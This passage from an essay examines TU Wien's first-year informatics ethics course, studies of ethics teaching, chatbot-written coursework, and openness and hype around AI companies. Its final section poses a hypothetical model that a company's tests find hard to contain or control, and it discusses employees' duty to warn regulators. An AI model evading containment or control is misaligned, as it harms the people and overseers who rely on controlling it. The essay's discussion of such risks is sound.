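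The two teachers called the experiment a success because feedback was largely positive. Few students answered the formal survey, so the feedback came mainly from a task in the final assignment that asked about their experience, along with informal comments in class. Students who write for a grade have a reason to praise the course, and those who dropped out never wrote a final reflection. The most believable published comment begins with a student's complaint that they could not at first work out what the course had taught them. The student saw its full value only during the final assignment.

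### Does ethics teaching change what students do?

In 2019, Frauenberger and Purgathofer left open the question of the course's long-term effect, and no published study seems to have followed their students since. Research elsewhere gives some idea of what to expect, though most of it relies on students' self-reports.

Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, 2025) tested a questionnaire on computing students and professionals in the United States. In the second of two surveys, with 464 usable responses, they asked whether people had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. Those who had were more confident that they could handle ethical issues and that employers would respond to concerns. They also agreed more with techno-solutionist statements, such as the claim that computing can solve any problem with enough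 resources, which is the opposite of what most ethics teachers want. This link was weaker than the link with confidence in oneself (standardised coefficients of 0.17 and 0.30).

Among respondents who had faced an ethical problem at work, the more confident were more likely to report acting on it. But Padiyath and colleagues could not tell whether confidence led to action or the reverse, and people who are already confident may be more likely to take an ethics course. General optimism could also explain why the same people trust both themselves and technology. The Vienna course at least tells students that wicked problems have no final solution. Its teachers could test whether this helps by giving each class the questionnaire before and after the course.

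*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Nearly all attended institutions that required some ethics teaching, but on average they ranked pay first among six considerations (2.31) and ethical concerns last (5.01). One respondent was ready to "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Researchers told respondents when they had applied to a company whose activities conflicted with their stated concerns, and only 55 per cent of those told then said they were less likely to apply.

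These results do not prove that ethics courses fail, because the sample was small and had no comparison group of untaught students, who might have cared even less. The respondents' excuses are more informative. Many argued that somebody else would take the job anyway, and a few that managers or legislators were responsible. A course can teach students to recognise these excuses as versions of the problem of many hands, but it cannot remove the financial need to take the job.

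More encouragingly, 22 per cent of respondents in the same survey were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but they estimated that only 1 per cent of people in their field felt that way. Students who believe they are alone in their concern have less reason to speak up. A compulsory course in which hundreds of beginners read one another's reflections might correct that belief with little effort, and this may be a better argument for the Vienna format than anything in the student feedback.

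Abdalla and colleagues also review earlier studies relevant to a first-year course. Horton and colleagues found that an ethics module in a technical course raised first-year students' reported interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical issues. More modules in the same semester did not raise their confidence further. The scores fell between semesters, and a later module brought them back up. In another study, Hedayati-Mehdiabadi asked students in a computing ethics course to make hypothetical decisions, and few referred to the ethical theories they had learned, which is discouraging for teachers who hope that a lecture on moral theories will guide students' decisions years later.

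Little is known about what students carry over into other courses. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a position paper in favour of such teaching, lists this among the open questions and notes that nobody appears to have tested it for theory courses. The existing evidence suggests that teaching raises students' interest and confidence for a while, and that they need reminders.

### After the first semester

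Vienna students get some reminders, at least on paper. TU Wien's *Studienplan (Curriculum) für das Bachelorstudium Informatik* (2026), in force since October, keeps the first-year course compulsory and also calls for ethics in many other modules. In operating systems, for instance, students should learn to reflect on the ethical and social effects of design decisions. The commitment looks thinner in the module on computer systems, which has a stock sentence about discussing gender, ethics and diversity but includes none of these topics in its list of contents, which runs from processors to network protocols.

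The first-year course carries only 6.5 of the degree's 180 credits, or about 160 hours of work, while compulsory mathematics and statistics carry 23. Some of the course's hours go to introducing students to academic work, the faculty and strategies for finishing their degree, according to TU Wien's *Studienplan (Curriculum) für das Bachelorstudium Technische Informatik* (2023), which makes the module compulsory for computer engineers as well.

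Purgathofer also teaches responsibility at master's level, in a three-credit course on RRI. *Responsible Research and Innovation VU (Purgathofer)*, a page on the student-run informatics wiki VoWi, lists the course as compulsory for the master's programme in Media and Human-Centered Computing and as last held in summer 2025. In winter 2018, groups of three or four students each presented an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* and used two research papers to discuss its technology and the ethical concerns it raised. One participant liked the course but wanted more time for discussion and suspected that the grade had depended only on attendance. The students required to take the course have chosen a human-centred specialisation, so they probably have the least need to be reminded of their responsibility.

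Purgathofer's older personal website describes, without naming them, two other courses he has taught on technology and society. One dealt with friction between social and technical development over matters such as copyright, privacy and spam. The other examined a different potentially disruptive technology each year, mostly in workshops. It is unclear whether either still runs. He also wrote a paper with Weiss, Vrecar and colleagues (2021), *Using the Design of Adversarial Chatbots*, on introducing computer science students to the ethics of AI through a design exercise.

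Such courses can be hard to sustain. Students at TU Wien started "Critical Algorithm Studies" in 2016, and Purgathofer is not among the lecturers who reported on it. In *How to teach the study of algorithms*, Fischer, Cech and colleagues (2023) describe constant pressure to justify the course's relevance to computer scientists. Most of its lecturers had left the university within six years, and successors were hard to find. A compulsory course under a permanent professor is much safer, though it too depends heavily on one person.

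The online version of *Ways of Thinking in Informatics* could make the material less dependent on Purgathofer. It opened on 13 October 2023 on iMooX, an Austrian platform for free courses, with money from the education ministry, and has had 1,609 participants. The course is in German, and its licence allows other teachers to reuse and adapt the material. Participants watch videos, do exercises and take quizzes, and those who answer at least 75 per cent of the quiz questions correctly receive a confirmation. Quizzes can test whether someone can tell design thinking from critical thinking, but they are much less suited to the final assignment, in which students have to defend one perspective against people who have taken another.

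## Applying the view to artificial intelligence

Students in "Ways of Thinking in Informatics" do mostly written coursework, which a chatbot can now write for them. Purgathofer's documented comments on generative AI mostly concern such problems in teaching and research. Applying the rest of his position to AI companies takes some inference.

### What Purgathofer has said about AI

Purgathofer was teaching about AI before ChatGPT appeared. TU Wien lists a 2023 book chapter he wrote with Weiss and colleagues on using adversarial chatbots to teach responsible AI, which followed their 2021 paper on the same exercise.

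On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, Purgathofer (2022) advertised a bachelor's thesis topic in *the role of chatgpt in teaching and learning*. He wrote that the program's "glorious" talent for "stochastic parroting" endangered simple writing tasks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had coined "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for programs that string words together by probability without grasping their meaning. Purgathofer wrote that asking students to summarise something would soon be "a completely useless assignment". He added that ChatGPT could produce "quite competent code", so introductory programming courses had the same problem. The thesis was to survey the debate and develop countermeasures for first-semester courses with more than 500 students.

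In January 2024, Purgathofer and Marjo Rauhala were due to lecture to university teachers on *AI versus ethics in teaching*. According to the announcement, services such as ChatGPT raised new questions for teachers, some of which might be "old questions in new guises". That May, he and Klaudia Zotzmann-Koch (2024) discussed generative AI, legislation, lobbying, what people should learn at school, and what society wants in *Gesellschaft und KI*, an episode of her data-protection podcast.

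In November 2024 Purgathofer gave a general audience a talk called *Künstliche »Intelligenz«* ("artificial 'intelligence'"), and in December he spoke on *Digitale Kultur & AI* at a meeting about scientific integrity. In January 2025 he spoke about AI in personnel management at the headquarters of the Austrian railways. TU Wien lists these talks without their text, and the quotation marks around "intelligence" are not enough to show what he argued.

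### Written work as evidence of learning

"Parroting" refers to how a language model writes. It chooses a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not check the text against the facts. Biographies are full of dates, places and quarrels, so a likely continuation of a text about a famous man can contain all of these and still be false. A reader who knows little about the man will not notice, because the false sentences are as well written as the true ones. Newer systems can look things up and check their drafts, so such errors are a poor measure of what AI can do now. They are still a reason for caution if a student cannot check an answer.

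Good summaries are a bigger problem for teachers than false ones. Purgathofer's notice does not explain why the assignment would become useless, but the reason is easy to infer. Teachers set essays to get students to read and think. They cannot watch this happen, so they grade the finished essay instead.

Suppose 100 students have to summarise an article and 70 of them read it. If 90 per cent of the readers hand in a good summary, but only 10 per cent of the others do, the teacher receives 66 good summaries, 63 of them (95 per cent) from readers. A good summary is then strong evidence that the student read the article. With a chatbot, 90 per cent of the non-readers can hand in good summaries too. The teacher then receives 90 good summaries, 63 of them (70 per cent) from readers. Since 70 per cent of the whole class read the article, a good summary is no longer evidence that the student did.

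Gedenryd made a similar criticism of Pappus, that a finished proof does not show how the mathematician found it. Teachers could never be sure how an essay was written either, because some parents write their children's homework. ChatGPT made this deception free and available to everyone.

One remedy is to look at the process directly. The Vienna course already divides its assignments into stages and asks for reflections and peer reviews, but a chatbot can write those as well. The meeting between each project group and its tutor is harder to fake, though a student can stay silent and let the others answer. Talking to each student alone for ten minutes would take 133 hours for a class of 800. Teachers could also allow AI and set harder tasks, so that students again have to work for a good result, but they would have to keep raising the difficulty as AI improves.

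### Openness and secrecy

In *open science, open source, open society*, a talk at Vienna's Open Science Day in May, Purgathofer (2026) discussed AI's effect on research. In the abstract, he connects the origins of science with open and critical discourse. He writes that modern universities find this ideal very difficult to uphold because of funding constraints, the demands of publishing and the practical limits of open discussion. Text-generating AI, he writes, "reduces this practice to absurdity" and leaves researchers standing "amid the ruins of the mechanisms intended to guarantee scientific integrity".

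The abstract does not explain how AI does this, but the trouble with student essays suggests an answer. Appointment committees and funders often count papers, treating each one as a sign that somebody did research. Once a paper takes almost no effort to produce, the count means very little. On this reading, AI has exposed a weakness that universities created when they began to reward publications.

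"Ruins" is too strong for some fields. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, and researchers can rerun a published program on published data. The damage is worst where readers have to trust that the interviews took place. Openness helps there too, since forging fifty recordings takes more work than forging a summary of them, but AI is reducing that work as well.

The first-year course taught the value of openness long before ChatGPT. In *Ways of Thinking in Informatics*, Frauenberger and Purgathofer explain that they begin with alchemy because it depended on secrets and isolation. If an alchemist hid a recipe, nobody else could correct its mistakes or build on it. They write that one of the key insights behind the scientific revolution was that open exchange and criticism should replace this secrecy. From then on, anyone could in principle reproduce and check a result,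 whatever the church or the ruling elite taught.

Frauenberger and Purgathofer see a present-day parallel in academic patenting and privately funded research, which have increased the need for secrecy, especially in informatics. They worry about unknown side effects on accountability and the production of knowledge. They wrote this in 2019 about informatics in general, but their concern fits today's AI companies well, because outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a model that a company keeps private.

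The contrast slightly oversimplifies the history. Robert Boyle, who urged experimenters in the seventeenth century to report their methods in full, kept much of his own alchemy secret. A more serious objection is that secrecy can protect people. A student who had learned the course's criminal thinking would point out that a company that publishes a powerful model also gives it to attackers and can't take it back.

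But independent evaluators could check a company's claims without everyone having the model. They could test it in confidence and publish their findings. This would work only if the company could neither pick friendly evaluators nor suppress what they found. Even then, the public would have to trust experts, which the Austrian Constitutional Court did not accept for elections.

### AI hype and AI progress

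AI hype means public claims about AI that go beyond the evidence. People who complain about it may mean that AI is weaker than its sellers pretend, or that the sellers have too much power and answer to nobody. Progress in AI can refute the complaint about weakness but has little bearing on the one about power.

Evidence has gone against the belief that AI is weak. When ChatGPT came out, it often got long multiplications wrong. Less than three years later, in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

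"Stochastic parroting" is a poor description of systems that can do this. But Purgathofer used the phrase in a notice about coursework, where he also praised ChatGPT's code and correctly predicted that AI would soon make a common assignment pointless. He was not predicting that AI would stall.

Progress in AI also does not show that the companies avoided hype, because a claim can go beyond the evidence and still come true, like a correct guess about a coin toss. But a company that is repeatedly right probably knows something, so critics should check its past forecasts before they dismiss the next one.

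Criticism of a system's design can remain valid however much the technology improves. On his blog, Purgathofer mentions an article reporting that algorithms still show biases after adjusting for workers' race and gender, and remarks that its title alone raises some obvious questions. One is what the software is supposed to predict.

Suppose a firm wants to hire people who will stay for five years, and 100 women and 100 men apply. Because the firm offers parents no part-time work, only 40 of the women would stay, compared with 60 of the men. A program that picks half of each group at random would recommend 50 women and 50 men, while one that predicts perfectly who will stay would recommend 40 women and 60 men. Better prediction makes the result less equal and does nothing about the lack of part-time work. The developers made the mistake of accepting the manager's account of the problem, as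 did the developers who overbooked the clinic.

Critics of a company's power still need evidence of their own, such as whether rejected applicants can appeal and who may inspect the program. If AI were mostly empty talk, its builders would have less to answer for, although even a bad program does harm when a judge trusts it. Rapid progress therefore strengthens the case for holding builders responsible, even though it weakens one popular reason for distrusting them.

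### Employees who doubt their own models

The idea of builders' responsibility is harder to apply to the companies that build the strongest models. The following hypothetical case is not Purgathofer's. Suppose a company has a model far more powerful than anything it sells, and its employees have found the model hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many no longer believe the company can release it safely. Some think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. The managers are considering keeping the model for internal use only.

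Builders rarely have such a good chance to foresee harm. The Collingridge dilemma is milder than usual here because they have tested the model and seen trouble before any release, so they know some of the risks while they can still act on them. The employees' doubts do not prove that a release would end badly, and their disagreement about whether the problem is fixable shows how much they still don't know. But anticipating harm does not require a correct forecast. If a company releases a model despite such doubts and the model does the kind of harm its employees feared, the company cannot call that harm unforeseeable.

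The employees have much less power. So many people work on a release that few of them could stop it alone, and the company could replace anyone who resigned. But they know things that outsiders don't, so their main duty is to tell somebody who can act. If their managers already know and go ahead anyway, that means telling a regulator or an independent evaluator, which confidentiality rules may forbid. Secrecy then not only slows down science but also keeps people who know about a danger from warning those who could prevent it.

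Keeping the model inside the company would not make it safe, because a system that is hard to contain can do damage there too, and fewer outsiders will be able to notice. Framing the problem as whether the model is safe to release leaves out this risk. The employees who want training to stop frame the problem differently and ask whether the company should build the next model at all. A test designed to decide about a release will not answer that question.

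A promise by the managers to slow down if necessary commits them to nothing as long as they decide what is necessary. To meet RRI's standard of responsiveness, the company could announce beforehand which results would lead it to stop a release or a training run, and who has the authority to stop it.

Managers may object that a competitor will release a similar model anyway. Many of the students Abdalla and colleagues surveyed gave a similar excuse for taking a job. The excuse is better for a company than for a student, because holding back alone may let a more careless competitor take the lead. But it does not excuse a company from letting outsiders test its models or from supporting rules that would also bind its competitors.
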